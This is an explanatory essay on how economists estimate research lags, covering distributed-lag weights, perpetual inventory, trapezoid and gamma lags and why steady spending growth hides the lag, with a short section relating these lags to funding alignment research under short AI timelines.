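# Research lags in economics: how they are estimated and what they imply for slow alignment research under short AI timelines

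## What a research lag is and how economists represent it

A research lag is the delay between spending money on research and the rise in productivity that results. Economists study it because governments want to know when an extra dollar of research spending this year will raise productivity, and for how long. The effect hardly ever arrives all at once. Money spent on breeding a new wheat variety does nothing for farm output while the breeders work. Its effect grows each year as farmers adopt the variety, then shrinks once a better variety replaces it. Economists therefore describe the delay with a distributed lag, a model in which this year's productivity depends on research spending in many earlier years, each with its own weight.

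Budget offices need such a model. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025), which estimates the effects of legislation for the US Congress, says the economic effects of more federal research funding depend partly on how quickly agencies spend the money and, separately, on how quickly it raises private-sector productivity. The gap between a decision to fund research and the outlay is often long (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, *The Returns to Government R&D*). The equations below measure the lag from the outlay, so anyone measuring from the vote in Congress has to add that gap.

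### Productivity and the knowledge stock

The outcome in most of these studies is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs. Agricultural studies call it multifactor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of its handbook of methods, that it follows an approach Robert Solow published in 1957. This approach starts with the growth of output and subtracts the growth of each input multiplied by that input's share in the value of output.

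BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in the US private nonfarm business sector rose 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 per cent and labour input 1.1 per cent. BLS combines these into a 1.7 per cent rise in inputs, which implies a weight on capital of a little over a third. TFP growth is the part of output growth that inputs do not account for, and BLS put it at 0.8 per cent (the rounded figures would give 0.9). Research is only one source of TFP growth. BLS also lists economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses, which is one reason to check a correlation between research and TFP before treating it as an effect of research.

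Two agricultural economists, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, set out the pair of equations on which most studies of research and productivity rest:

`TFP_t = b0 × K_t^b1`

`K_t = w_0 × R_t + w_1 × R_(t-1) + w_2 × R_(t-2) + ...`

The second is usually shortened to K_t = sum of w_n × R_(t-n), where t is the year, R is research spending adjusted for inflation, and R_(t-n) is spending n years earlier. K is the knowledge stock, the weighted sum of past research spending that the model assumes affects productivity today. The constant b0 sets the scale.

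The exponent b1 is an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity associated with a 1 per cent change in the knowledge stock. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate it at about 0.11 for the stock of government-funded research in the US. At that value, a 10 per cent larger stock is associated with about 1 per cent higher productivity, and a doubled stock with about 8 per cent higher productivity. Returns diminish quickly, though 1 per cent of an economy as large as the US is a great deal of money.

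That leaves w_n, the lag weight, which is the contribution of one unit of research spending to the knowledge stock n years later. It can be read in two directions. Looking back from today, w_3 tells an economist how far the spending of three years ago counts in the present stock. Looking forward, it is what a dollar spent now will add to the stock in three years' time. The forward reading answers the government's question, because the chain rule gives the effect of an extra dollar this year on productivity n years from now:

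`effect after n years = b1 × (TFP / K) × w_n`

with TFP and K taken at their values in that later year. The ratio of TFP to K moves slowly, so nearly all of the timing comes from the weights, while b1 governs the size. CBO's analysts keep the same two things apart. In the National Science Board's *Measuring Short- and Long-Term Impacts of S&E Activity* (2026), the summary of CBO's framework has how much research affects productivity and how quickly it does so as separate factors.

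Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles K, and a smaller b0 cancels that change exactly. Most studies hold the weights constant over time, so a dollar spent in 1950 and a dollar spent in 2000 follow the same schedule. Alston and Pardey observe that this amounts to assuming constant research productivity. That is a strong assumption to make when applying an old schedule to a new field.

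### Gestation, adoption and depreciation

Each weight combines three processes, which *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) traces through the life of a new crop variety.

Research begins with a gestation lag, the years before spending has any effect on productivity. Crop breeders, for example, cross parent lines, grow the seed in trials, select the best plants, adjust them, and multiply the seed until there is enough to sell. For genetically engineered crops, gathering the evidence that regulators require adds several years. The project has costs but no benefits during the gestation lag, so the weights for those years are zero.

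The adoption lag follows, covering the years between a usable result and its widest use, and the weights rise during this period. Farmers hear about a new variety, try it on their own soil and sometimes wait for a version that suits the local climate. Buyers may also need time to adjust. Canola came from rapeseed that people could not eat, and food processors and consumers took time to get used to it. Public resistance slowed the spread of pasteurised milk.

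The last process is knowledge depreciation, in which old research loses its effect as newer research supersedes it or as its results stop working. The second happens in wheat when rust fungi mutate and overcome the resistance bred into a variety. Some research spending therefore goes into keeping yields where they are, and agricultural economists call this maintenance research.

Whether knowledge depreciates at all is debatable. The economist Kenneth Boulding noted in the 1960s that knowledge does not physically wear out but becomes less useful as the world changes. Even a crop variety that farmers have abandoned may be a parent of later varieties. Alston and colleagues found that 31 of the 133 documented ancestors of Pioneer 2375, a spring wheat released in 1989, dated from before 1920. They conclude that some effects of research last forever, so the true lag is infinite and any schedule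 with an end date is an approximation.

Multiplying the share of farmers who use a result by the share of its original advantage that remains gives a rough picture of the combination. A variety that half of farmers grow and that has kept 80 per cent of its advantage gets a weight of 0.4, compared with 1 if all of them grew it and it had kept its full advantage. During gestation no farmers use the result, so the weight is zero. Later, use rises while the remaining advantage shrinks, so the weight climbs to a peak and then falls.

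Alston and colleagues compare research to an orchard, which costs money for years before it bears fruit. By contrast, when BLS adds up the stock of physical capital, it counts equipment at full capacity when new and lowers that capacity as the equipment ages. Yet according to the working paper *Estimating the Economic and Budgetary Effects of Research Investments*, many US federal agencies still model research spending like any other investment, such as physical capital.

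The weights for a national budget are also averages over very different projects. Advice to farmers can produce benefits within a year, whereas genomics research may take decades. A single schedule for "agricultural research" blends the two, so individual projects need not follow it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government spends 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 million dollars on a research programme in five successive years, 100 million in all, and then stops. Here are two invented schedules of weights, each adding up to one.

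| Years since spending | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow weights | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In year 5 the fast weights give a knowledge stock of 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28. The slow weights give 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, because the 60 million of the last two years have not yet had any effect. The same sum for every year gives this:

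| Year | Spending | Stock, fast weights | Stock, slow weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 23 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 28 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both columns add up to 100, so the two schedules differ only in timing. To convert the stocks into productivity, suppose they add to an existing stock of 1,000, which other spending keeps constant, and that the elasticity of productivity with respect to the stock is 0.1. Productivity in year 5 is then 0.28 per cent higher under the fast weights and 0.07 per cent higher under the slow ones. By year 8, three years after the money ran out, the fast programme no longer has any effect, while the slow one is at its peak, raising productivity by 0.21 per cent. An evaluator who reported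 in year 5 would have judged the slow programme a poor investment.

Economists summarise a schedule with several numbers. The peak lag is the number of years after spending at which the weight is largest. The mean lag is the average delay, with each year counted in proportion to its weight. The total length is the last year with a weight above zero. The slow weights have a peak lag of 3 years, a mean lag of 4.2 years and a total length of 7 years, while the fast weights have a peak lag of 0, a mean lag of 0.7 years and a total length of 2 years. The same estimate could therefore be described as showing that research in a field "takes three years" or that it "takes seven".

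If the government instead spends a steady 20 million a year forever, the stock settles at 20 under both schedules and productivity stops growing. Alston and Pardey concede that this may surprise people, but it follows for any schedule of finite length, because under constant spending new research eventually only replaces what depreciates. If the budget then rises permanently to 22 million, the stock rises to 22 and productivity ends up about 1 per cent higher. This takes two years with the fast weights and seven with the slow weights.

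*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, uses a different model, in which research raises productivity immediately and permanently, so steady spending keeps productivity rising. Bloom and colleagues divided productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same period, found that this ratio had fallen steeply, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. When Alston and Pardey repeated the calculation, they got almost the same result, a fall by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005. They reject Bloom and colleagues' conclusion because dividing one year's growth by the same year's research ignores the lag and the depreciation.

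### Basic research, applied research and development

How plausible a schedule is depends partly on the type of research. US statistics divide research and development (R&D) into three types, whose official definitions the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics has collected in *Definitions of Research and Development*. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or improve old ones, and adds some knowledge along the way.

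The White House budget office tells agencies to count a study of how plant genomes change as basic research, but not work to optimise the genome of one crop species. Routine product testing and routine debugging of existing software do not count as R&D at all.

Most R&D spending goes to development. Of the $937 billion of R&D performed in the United States in 2023, $625 billion was experimental development, $174 billion applied research and $138 billion basic research, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Governments devote a larger share of their R&D spending to basic research than companies do. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that over the postwar period, government spending on basic research averaged 0.23 per cent of GDP and private spending 0.14 per cent, while private spending on development was well above the government's.

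All three definitions classify work by its purpose and leave out how long it takes to yield returns, so economists have to use data to find out whether basic research has a long lag. The National Science Board does expect basic research to take longer than development to yield returns, and it considers those returns more uncertain.

### Research that has to arrive in time

The lag matters to people who fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of these funders have short AI timelines, meaning that they expect powerful AI soon. An AI timeline is a forecast, expressed as a probability distribution over dates, of when AI will reach a stated capability, such as doing scientific research without human help. A funder with a short timeline can choose between work that could go into next year's systems and theoretical work that may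 need a decade to mature, and has to judge how much of the theoretical work will still be of use. Economists have spent some sixty years estimating how long research takes to have an effect, so their work is an obvious place to look for numbers.

The funder's problem differs from the government's because alignment research may face a deadline, after which a result can no longer affect the outcome it was meant for. A productivity gain that comes ten years late is worth less than a prompt one, but it is still worth something. A method for detecting deception in AI systems cannot prevent a disaster that has already happened. If the two schedules in the example described alignment projects and the deadline fell three years after the spending, the fast project would have delivered its whole effect by then and the slow one 40 per cent. Nobody knows the date of the deadline, so the full calculation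 has to run over the whole timeline, and the result depends on how much of the weight falls early much more than on the total length of the lag.

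## Choosing the shape of the lag

The estimated share of a research programme's effect that arrives early depends heavily on the shape of the lag weights, which economists usually choose before estimating anything. A regression could instead estimate a separate weight for each year of delay, but research budgets change little from one year to the next, so the regression cannot separate the effect of spending nine years ago from that of spending ten years ago. Weights estimated this way tend to swing between positive and negative (Huffman and Evenson 2006, *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts on State Agricultural Productivity?*), as if research helped farmers after nine years and harmed them after ten.

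In a 1979 passage that Alston and colleagues quote, Zvi Griliches, whose 1957 study of hybrid corn became the prototype for this literature, advised economists to assume a shape from prior knowledge and "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions". Most did assume a shape, though not always from much prior knowledge. Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998) complain in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge* that studies typically imposed arbitrary restrictions on the length and shape of the lag.

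### The perpetual inventory model

Economists who study companies mostly use the perpetual inventory model. Each year they take last year's knowledge stock, subtract a fixed share for depreciation and add new research spending:

`K_t = (1 − d) × K_(t-1) + R_(t-g)`

Here d is the annual rate of depreciation and g is the gestation lag in years. Replacing K_(t-1) with its own version of the equation, then doing the same for K_(t-2) and so on, gives the lag weights:

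`w_n = 0 for n < g`

`w_n = (1 − d)^(n−g) for n ≥ g`

With d at 15 per cent and no gestation lag, 100 million dollars spent this year adds 100 million to the stock immediately. It counts for 85 million next year, 72 million the year after and 20 million after ten years. The weight halves about every four years and never reaches zero.

The largest weight always falls in year g, whatever the depreciation rate. An economist can therefore delay the start of the benefits but cannot make them build up gradually. The model assumes that everyone who will ever adopt the result has done so by the end of the gestation lag. Alston and colleagues compare this to buying a car, which is at its best on the day of purchase.

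The model is attractive because it needs very little data. Last year's stock and one year's spending are enough to compute this year's stock. Bronwyn Hall and Jacques Mairesse, for example, had data on 16 years of research spending by French manufacturing firms. They built stocks with a one-year delay and depreciation rates of 15, 25 and, in effect, 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, the stock is just last year's spending. A 50-year lag would have required 50 years of spending records before the first usable year of productivity data.

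### Humps made of straight lines and polynomials

Agricultural economists have mostly chosen weights that rise before they fall. Robert Evenson used the simplest version in 1967, an inverted V, as Andersen (2019) notes in *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*, a review of the methods. The weights climb in a straight line to a peak m years after the spending, then drop at the same pace:

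`w_n = n / m for n from 0 to m`

`w_n = (2m − n) / m for n from m to 2m`

The year of the peak determines the whole profile. If the peak comes in year 10, about half of the total effect has arrived by then, and the research stops having any effect in year 20. This simplicity requires assuming that a technology fades exactly as quickly as it spread.

Shirley Almon's polynomial lag, from 1965, gives the data more say. The economist assumes that the weights lie on a smooth curve such as a quadratic:

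`w_n = p + q × n + r × n²`

Putting this into the knowledge stock turns it into three sums:

`K_t = p × sum of R_(t-n) + q × sum of n × R_(t-n) + r × sum of n² × R_(t-n)`

For a lag of thirty years, a regression then has to estimate three numbers instead of thirty-one. The formula can produce negative weights, so economists often force the curve to zero just before the first year and just after the last. With a quadratic, the weights are then proportional to (n + 1) × (L + 1 − n), where L is the length of the lag. They peak at exactly half of L, giving a rounded version of Evenson's V. A quadratic also falls more and more steeply after its peak, so it poorly describes a technology that farmers give up slowly over decades.

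Evenson later dropped the symmetry. He and Wallace Huffman used a trapezoid that runs for 35 years, with two years of zero weight, seven of rising weights, six at a constant maximum and twenty of decline. Written out year by year, with the maximum set to 1, one version is:

`w_n = 0 for n = 0 and 1`

`w_n = (n − 1) / 8 for n = 2 to 8`

`w_n = 1 for n = 9 to 14`

`w_n = (35 − n) / 21 for n = 15 to 34`

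Huffman and Evenson did not estimate these breakpoints. They followed Griliches's general conclusion that research takes a short time to have an effect, then has a growing effect, and eventually becomes obsolete. They argue that the exact breakpoints matter little, because any other trapezoid of the same total length would produce a closely correlated research stock. They also acknowledge that if the true pattern is far from a trapezoid, the measurement error biases the estimated effect of research towards zero.

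The same study used quite different weights for two other kinds of work, making three lag profiles within a single sector. For agricultural extension, the public service that advises farmers, the current year gets a weight of one half and the next four years get roughly a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second. Private research, which Huffman and Evenson measured by patents, gets trapezoidal weights lasting nineteen years.

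### The gamma lag

Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, replaced the straight lines with a smooth curve. With no gestation lag, the weights of a gamma lag are in proportion to:

`w_n = (n + 1)^(a/(1−a)) × c^n for n = 0 to L`

Both a and c are at least 0 and less than 1, and L is 50 years in their work. The economist divides each weight by the sum of the weights so that they add up to one. If there is a gestation lag of g years, n − g replaces n, and the weights before year g are zero.

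Two forces work against each other in the formula. The term in n + 1 grows each year, quickly at first and then more slowly, while c^n shrinks by the same percentage every year. The weights rise as long as growth is the stronger of the two. To find the peak, take the logarithm of the weight:

`ln w_n = a/(1−a) × ln(n + 1) + n × ln c`

The slope of this with respect to n is a/((1−a)(n + 1)) + ln c. Setting the slope to zero and solving gives the peak lag:

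`n* = −a / ((1−a) × ln c) − 1`

With a = 0.90 and c = 0.70, a/(1−a) is 9 and ln c is −0.357, so the peak comes at 9/0.357 − 1, or about year 24. With a = 0.80 and c = 0.75, it comes at 4/0.288 − 1, or about year 13. Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013), a blog post about the 2011 paper, plots both curves. The post sets the gestation lag to zero for farm research but suggests that a long one would suit pharmaceuticals, where drugs need regulatory approval before sale.

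Setting the gestation lag to zero is less drastic with a gamma lag than in the perpetual inventory model. As Andersen points out, a gamma lag's early weights can be so small that they amount to a gestation period.

Yao and Andersen (2010), in *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective*, also note that the gamma lag has no negative weights, is smooth with one peak, and can put more weight on early or late years. They try 64 gamma lags, and varying the two parameters changes the shape greatly. With both parameters at 0.60, the peak comes in year 2 and half of the weight arrives within three years. With both at 0.95, the formula puts the peak in year 369, so the weights are still rising when the lag ends at 50 years.

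This flexibility makes the lag's shape sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Raising c from 0.70 to 0.75 while a stays at 0.90 moves the peak from year 24 to year 30. Readers of a study that uses a gamma lag should therefore check where it peaks before drawing conclusions about timing.

The perpetual inventory model is also a special case of this formula. When a is 0, the first term equals 1 in every year, so the weights are c^n, or geometric depreciation at a rate of 1 − c. Fifteen per cent depreciation is a gamma lag with a = 0 and c = 0.85. In this sense, industrial and agricultural economists disagree about one parameter, a, which determines whether the benefits of research build up before they decline.

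### How much of the weight arrives early

The table gives the share of each profile's total weight that falls within 5, 10 and 20 years. The year of spending counts as year 0, and each column includes its final year.

| Profile | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, no gestation lag | 62% | 83% | 97% |
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, two-year gestation lag | 48% | 77% | 95% |
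| Perpetual inventory, 5% depreciation, no gestation lag | 26% | 43% | 66% |
| Trapezoid, 35 years | 6% | 28% | 74% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 13 | 4% | 24% | 74% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 24 | under 0.1% | 1% | 25% |

After ten years, research spending has had 83 per cent of its effect under the standard industrial profile, but 1 per cent under the gamma lag that peaks at year 24. Both describe research spending in the United States. A funder who cares about the next decade could reach opposite decisions depending on which lag they use.

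Research can have a long-lasting effect and still deliver much of it early. In the row with 5 per cent depreciation, the effect lasts longer than under the trapezoid, and a third of it is still to come after 20 years. Yet 43 per cent of the total arrives within ten years, against 28 per cent for the trapezoid, because the effect starts with no delay for development and adoption.

The trapezoid and the gamma lag that peaks at year 13 are nearly interchangeable. Alston and Pardey report that when Shanchao Wang and colleagues fitted a gamma lag to US farm data in 2022, it was almost identical to the trapezoid. Alston and colleagues had argued in 2008 that the trapezoid is too short and peaks too early, and that it suits the adoption of a finished technology better than research and adoption together. Their preferred model, which used logarithms of productivity and knowledge, peaked at year 24,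 while a variant using levels peaked at year 13. They chose the logarithmic version because it performed better statistically and was closer to what they expected. The shape of the lag for farm research therefore remains quite uncertain, but in every hump-shaped lag in the table, less than a third of the effect comes within ten years.

### The dispute between industrial and agricultural economists

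Studies of industrial research rarely use a hump-shaped lag. Devin Serfas and colleagues compiled 1,464 estimates of the return to industrial research from 128 studies, and Alston and Pardey summarise them. Of these estimates, 97.3 per cent use the perpetual inventory model and 88.2 per cent allow no gestation lag. The depreciation rate is exactly 15 per cent in 64.4 per cent of the estimates and higher in another 4.5 per cent.

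In 2008 Alston and colleagues called these models "fundamentally implausible", even for the most applied industrial research. They argued that many projects take five to ten years to have any effect on productivity. Under the 15 per cent model, between half and four-fifths of the investment has depreciated by then. Griliches, who had used the 15 per cent rate himself, wrote in 1992 that it was "just not possible" for such effects to be more or less contemporaneous with the research.

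They also point to the spread of machines that farmers bought from industry. Fewer than 5 per cent of US farms had a tractor before 1920, and the share levelled off at almost 90 per cent only in the early 1970s. Electricity reached 7 per cent of farms in 1920 and over 90 per cent thirty years later. The tractor is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tractor of 1970 had hydraulics, power take-off and pneumatic tyres that early models lacked. Part of the fifty years was therefore spent on further research, as the authors acknowledge. A count of all tractors doesn't show how long a given year's research took to spread, which is what a lag study has to measure.

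Hybrid corn is a simpler example of the same point. Donald Jones, a breeder in Connecticut, proposed a practical method for producing the seed in 1918. Hybrids covered 10 per cent of Iowa's corn land in 1936 and 90 per cent only four years later. Other states had to wait for seed suited to their climate, and it took until 1960 for nearly all US corn to be hybrid. A national productivity figure adds up these local histories, so it rises far more slowly than adoption in any single state.

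The evidence for the 15 per cent rate is weak too. When the US statistical agencies built an account of research capital in 2007, Charles Ian Mead reviewed the evidence on depreciation. He covered five studies of particular industries, which gave rates from −11 to 52 per cent. He excluded one because he judged its rates unreasonably low in one half of the study and unreasonably high in the other. He averaged the remaining four for each industry, then scaled the averages so that they centred more closely on 15. He concluded that 15 per cent is consistent with the evidence, which is true, but the range is so wide that many other rates are too.

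Industrial economists have good replies to some of these points. Most company spending goes to development, much of which improves products already on sale, and customers who buy the new version every year don't take a decade to adopt it. Agriculture is also unusual, as Alston and colleagues explain, because crops take a season to grow, a variety bred for one soil and climate may fail in another, and production is spread over a very large number of small farms. Economists need further evidence before applying a lag measured on wheat to semiconductors.

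Direct tests leave that question open. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) rejected both the industrial models and those of growth theory, partly on prior grounds and partly with statistical tests, and preferred a 50-year gamma lag. But they ran the tests on US farm data, and almost nobody had defended the industrial models for agriculture. In *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) use evidence from other industries and conclude that industrial studies need longer lags with a different profile, though the evidence for agriculture is still far richer.

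Plausible regression results also don't show that the assumed lag shape is right. On the same farm data, the geometric lag gave estimates that Alston and Pardey call superficially plausible, though they consider that shape wholly implausible there. An industrial study can therefore report a sensible effect of research on productivity and still have the timing badly wrong.

Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated depreciation rates for US high-tech industries from 1987 to 2007 data, using a model of companies that look ahead to future profits. They allow two years before R&D starts to pay off, and their depreciation rates vary by industry and are generally above 15 per cent. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers suggest a longer delay of 6.5 years as a middling figure across all types of research.

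The two-year delay addresses the complaint that research cannot work on the day a company pays for it, but it lowers the share within ten years only slightly, from 83 to 77 per cent in the table. A delay of 6.5 years with the same depreciation would lower it to roughly half, about twice the share under the trapezoid or the earlier gamma lag. The rest of the gap comes from the years of gradual adoption and from the depreciation rate, and the dispute over depreciation is about whose losses the rate measures.

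### Private and social depreciation

Griliches in 1979, and later Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman, accepted Kenneth Boulding's point that knowledge does not wear out physically. They argued that it still loses value to the firm that owns the patent, because newer inventions displace the old one. The firm also finds it harder over time to keep the benefits to itself, which economists call a problem of appropriability.

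Suppose a firm invents a process that cuts the cost of making a product from 10 dollars to 8, and the industry makes a million units a year. While the patent holds, the firm can license the process for almost 2 dollars a unit and earn nearly 2 million dollars a year. When the patent expires, competitors copy the process and the price falls to 8 dollars. The firm's licence income drops to zero, so private depreciation is complete. Customers now save the 2 million dollars, and every factory still uses a fifth less input per unit than before the invention. Social depreciation, the loss of the invention's effect on the whole economy, is therefore zero.

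Company data tend to measure private depreciation. Li and Hall infer depreciation from profits, which disappear in the example. Studies that measure a firm's output by its sales can make the same mistake, because when competition forces the firm's price down, its productivity appears to fall even though its factory is as efficient as before. A private rate of 15 or 20 per cent is therefore not evidence that the rest of the economy loses the benefit that quickly.

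Displacement by newer inventions is harder to sort out. Suppose a competitor introduces a process that makes the product for 7 dollars. Whether the old process still contributes anything depends on what the competitor would have achieved without it. If the new process is an improvement on the old one, and would otherwise have cut the cost only to 9 dollars, the old invention still accounts for 2 of the 3 dollars saved. If the competitor would have reached 7 dollars anyway, the old invention now contributes nothing, and society has lost its effect just as the firm has. Social depreciation in this example is therefore between zero and the private rate. It is lower where later inventors build on earlier inventions, as wheat breeders do when they cross old varieties to make new ones.

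Social benefits also tend to arrive later than private ones. The firm starts earning as soon as it uses the process, but competitors need time to learn it, and their customers gain only after that. Lowering d in the perpetual inventory model would slow the decline but keep the peak at the start, so that change alone cannot turn a private profile into a social one.

According to Alston and colleagues, the 2007 US accounts covered research by government and non-profit institutions as well as business, but Mead had drawn the depreciation rates only from studies of business and particular industries. Applying those rates to public research was a mistake, because much of it has no owner whose profits could decay. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman are among the few economists who have used lower rates, suggesting 5 per cent for business research capital.

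### A rule for choosing

An analyst should first decide whose benefit to count. A company valuing its own laboratory needs the private profile. The perpetual inventory model is a reasonable choice for estimating it, with a gestation lag of about two years and a depreciation rate of 15 per cent, or the higher rates Li and Hall find for the company's industry. Drug companies need a longer gestation lag because regulators take years to approve a drug.

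A government or a charity wants the social profile, whose shape depends on the kind of research. For advice and training that people can use at once, the lag weights should be short, like those Huffman and Evenson gave to extension, with half of the effect in the first year. For development work on products that already have buyers, the perpetual inventory model is still adequate if it includes a gestation lag and the analyst runs it with depreciation rates of both 5 and 15 per cent, since nobody has a firm estimate of the social rate.

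Research that must go through development and then spread among many independent users needs a hump-shaped lag. For such applied work, the 35-year trapezoid and the gamma lag that peaks at year 13 give nearly the same results. For a national programme that mixes applied work with research far from any use, the gamma lag that peaks at year 24 is the better choice, at least in agriculture, where economists have tested it.

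Many projects will not fit into one of these groups. If the decision involves a specific date, the analyst can compute the share of weight that falls before that date under both the geometric profile and the hump. If the project looks worth funding under both, the analyst does not yet need to choose between them. If it looks worthwhile only under 15 per cent depreciation with no gestation lag, the case for funding it depends on assuming that research has effects from the day someone funds it.

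## Fitting the lag to spending and productivity data

After choosing a family of lag shapes, an economist still has to estimate the lag's parameters (two for the gamma lag) and the elasticity that links the knowledge stock to productivity. Economists usually do this by trial and error, building a knowledge stock from each candidate set of weights and keeping the one that tracks productivity most closely. But research spending has grown so steadily that very different lags often fit almost equally well.

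### The procedure

Fitting a lag requires research spending data that start well before the productivity data. If the lag lasts 50 years and the productivity data begin in 1949, the first year's stock needs spending back to 1899. Alston and colleagues had enough data for this, with productivity for 48 US states from 1949 to 2002 and public spending on farm research from 1890. For the UK, Thirtle, Piesse and Schimmelpfennig (2008), in *Modeling the length and shape of the R&D lag*, had farm productivity from 1953 but research spending only from 1940. With a 27-year lag, they could use productivity only from 1966 onwards. To fit a 35-year trapezoid, they had to assume that spending in each of the ten years before 1940 was the same as in 1940.

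The economist then removes inflation by dividing each year's spending by a price index. Using an index of research costs, such as the average salary of a university professor, shows how much research the money bought, while using a general price index shows what society gave up to pay for it. Between 1889 and 2006, US public spending on farm research grew by 7.1 per cent a year in current dollars and by 3.8 per cent after adjustment for research costs.

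Research in one state also helps farmers in others, so a state-level study needs a second stock for outside research. The economist has to decide how much weight to give research from each of the other states. One method, which Andersen attributes to Adam Jaffe, compares how two states divide their research budgets. The weight is the cosine of the angle between their lists of budget shares, which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the states have no field in common. Suppose one state spends 80 per cent on crops and 20 per cent on livestock. A state with a 60:40 split gets a weight of 0.94, and a state that studies only livestock gets 0.24.

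Next comes the functional form. A common version for state data is:

`ln TFP_it = a_i + b1 × ln K_it + b2 × ln S_it + c × W_it + u_it`

Here i is the state and t is the year. K is the stock from the state's own research, S is the stock from research by other states and the federal government, and W is an index of growing conditions. The constant a_i gives each state its own level of productivity, and u is the error, the part of productivity the equation doesn't explain. b1 and b2 are elasticities. The main alternative drops the logarithms, so an extra million dollars in the stock always adds the same amount to the productivity index.

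Whether the model uses logarithms affects the estimated lag as well as the elasticity. In the 48-state study, the best-fitting gamma lag peaked at year 24 with logarithms and at year 13 without them. The stock must follow a different path in each form to reproduce the same productivity series, so the lag weights differ too.

Yao and Andersen repeated the 48-state search, trying eight values for each of the two gamma parameters, from 0.60 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They fixed the length at 50 years and the gestation lag at zero. For each of the 64 pairs, they computed the weights, built both stocks for every state and year, and ran the regression on 2,592 observations (48 states over 54 years). They kept the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, the errors being the gaps between actual and predicted productivity. They did this with and without logarithms and for two measures of productivity,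 which makes 256 regressions.

The grid is coarse. One step in the second parameter moves the peak from year 24 to year 30, so reporting a single year makes the peak look much more certain than it is.

Economists can compare candidate lag models by their errors alone if the models all have the same number of parameters. Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to the same data, so when the number differs, economists use measures like the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter.

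The last step is to examine the errors. If they stay positive for several years and then negative for several more, the equation is missing something that changes slowly, possibly because the lag is wrong. The Durbin-Watson statistic tests for this and is close to 2 when one year's error does not help predict the next year's. In state data, errors can also be correlated across states, because a drought hits neighbouring states in the same year. Yao and Andersen assumed that errors were independent across states and years, so their 2,592 observations probably contain less information than 2,592 independent ones would. Andersen lists estimators that allow for such correlation.

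### Why steady growth hides the lag

Suppose that spending has always grown at a constant rate g. Spending n years ago was then:

`R_(t-n) = R_t × e^(−gn)`

Putting this into the knowledge stock gives:

`K_t = R_t × sum of w_n × e^(−gn)`

The sum does not contain t, so it is the same number every year. Call it C. In logarithms, the stock and the productivity equation become:

`ln K_t = ln R_t + ln C`

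`ln TFP_t = (ln b0 + b1 × ln C) + b1 × ln R_t`

The lag weights appear only in C, which shifts the constant. The regression estimates the constant as a whole and cannot separate C from b0, so every lag shape gives the same predictions, errors and elasticity.

The fast and slow schedules from the worked example in the first section have mean lags of 0.7 and 4.2 years. If spending grows at 5 per cent a year, the fast stock always equals 97 per cent of current spending and the slow stock always equals 81 per cent. One is a fixed multiple of the other, and a stock with a lag of fifty years would be too, so productivity data could not be used to tell which lag is right.

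Only departures from steady growth contain information about timing. If spending grew at 5 per cent and then levelled off, the fast stock would stop growing two years later and the slow stock seven years later. An economist could then look for the year productivity levelled off too, provided nothing else had changed.

The US record contains one such departure, a slowdown in the growth of public spending on farm research from the mid-1970s. A later slowdown in productivity growth might reveal the lag, but whether one appears depends on the measure. Alston and colleagues saw signs of slower productivity growth towards 2002. In Yao and Andersen's figures, productivity grew by 2.51 per cent a year in the 1970s and by only 1.10 per cent a year between 1990 and 2002. But they also measured productivity growth from prices, as the growth of input prices minus the growth of output prices, which should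 give the same answer in a perfectly competitive market. By that measure, productivity grew by 2.21 per cent a year after 1990, twice as fast as in the 1970s.

Yao and Andersen nevertheless got a very similar lag from both measures, so their result probably doesn't depend on that one slowdown. State data help because 48 spending histories contain more departures from trend than one national history.

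The same steadiness makes spending in neighbouring years collinear, meaning that the two move together too closely for a regression to separate their effects. Suppose an economist raises the coefficient on the logarithm of spending nine years ago by 0.5 and lowers the coefficient for ten years ago by 0.5. Predicted productivity then changes by half of one year's growth in spending. If that growth varies between 3 and 5 per cent, the prediction changes by between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. The constant absorbs the average of 2 per cent, leaving a difference of at most half a per cent in any year, which bad weather could easily hide. Yet 0.5 is the top of the range that Andersen gives for the total elasticity in published studies of public farm research, 0.2 to 0.5.

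### Assumed shapes and truncated lags
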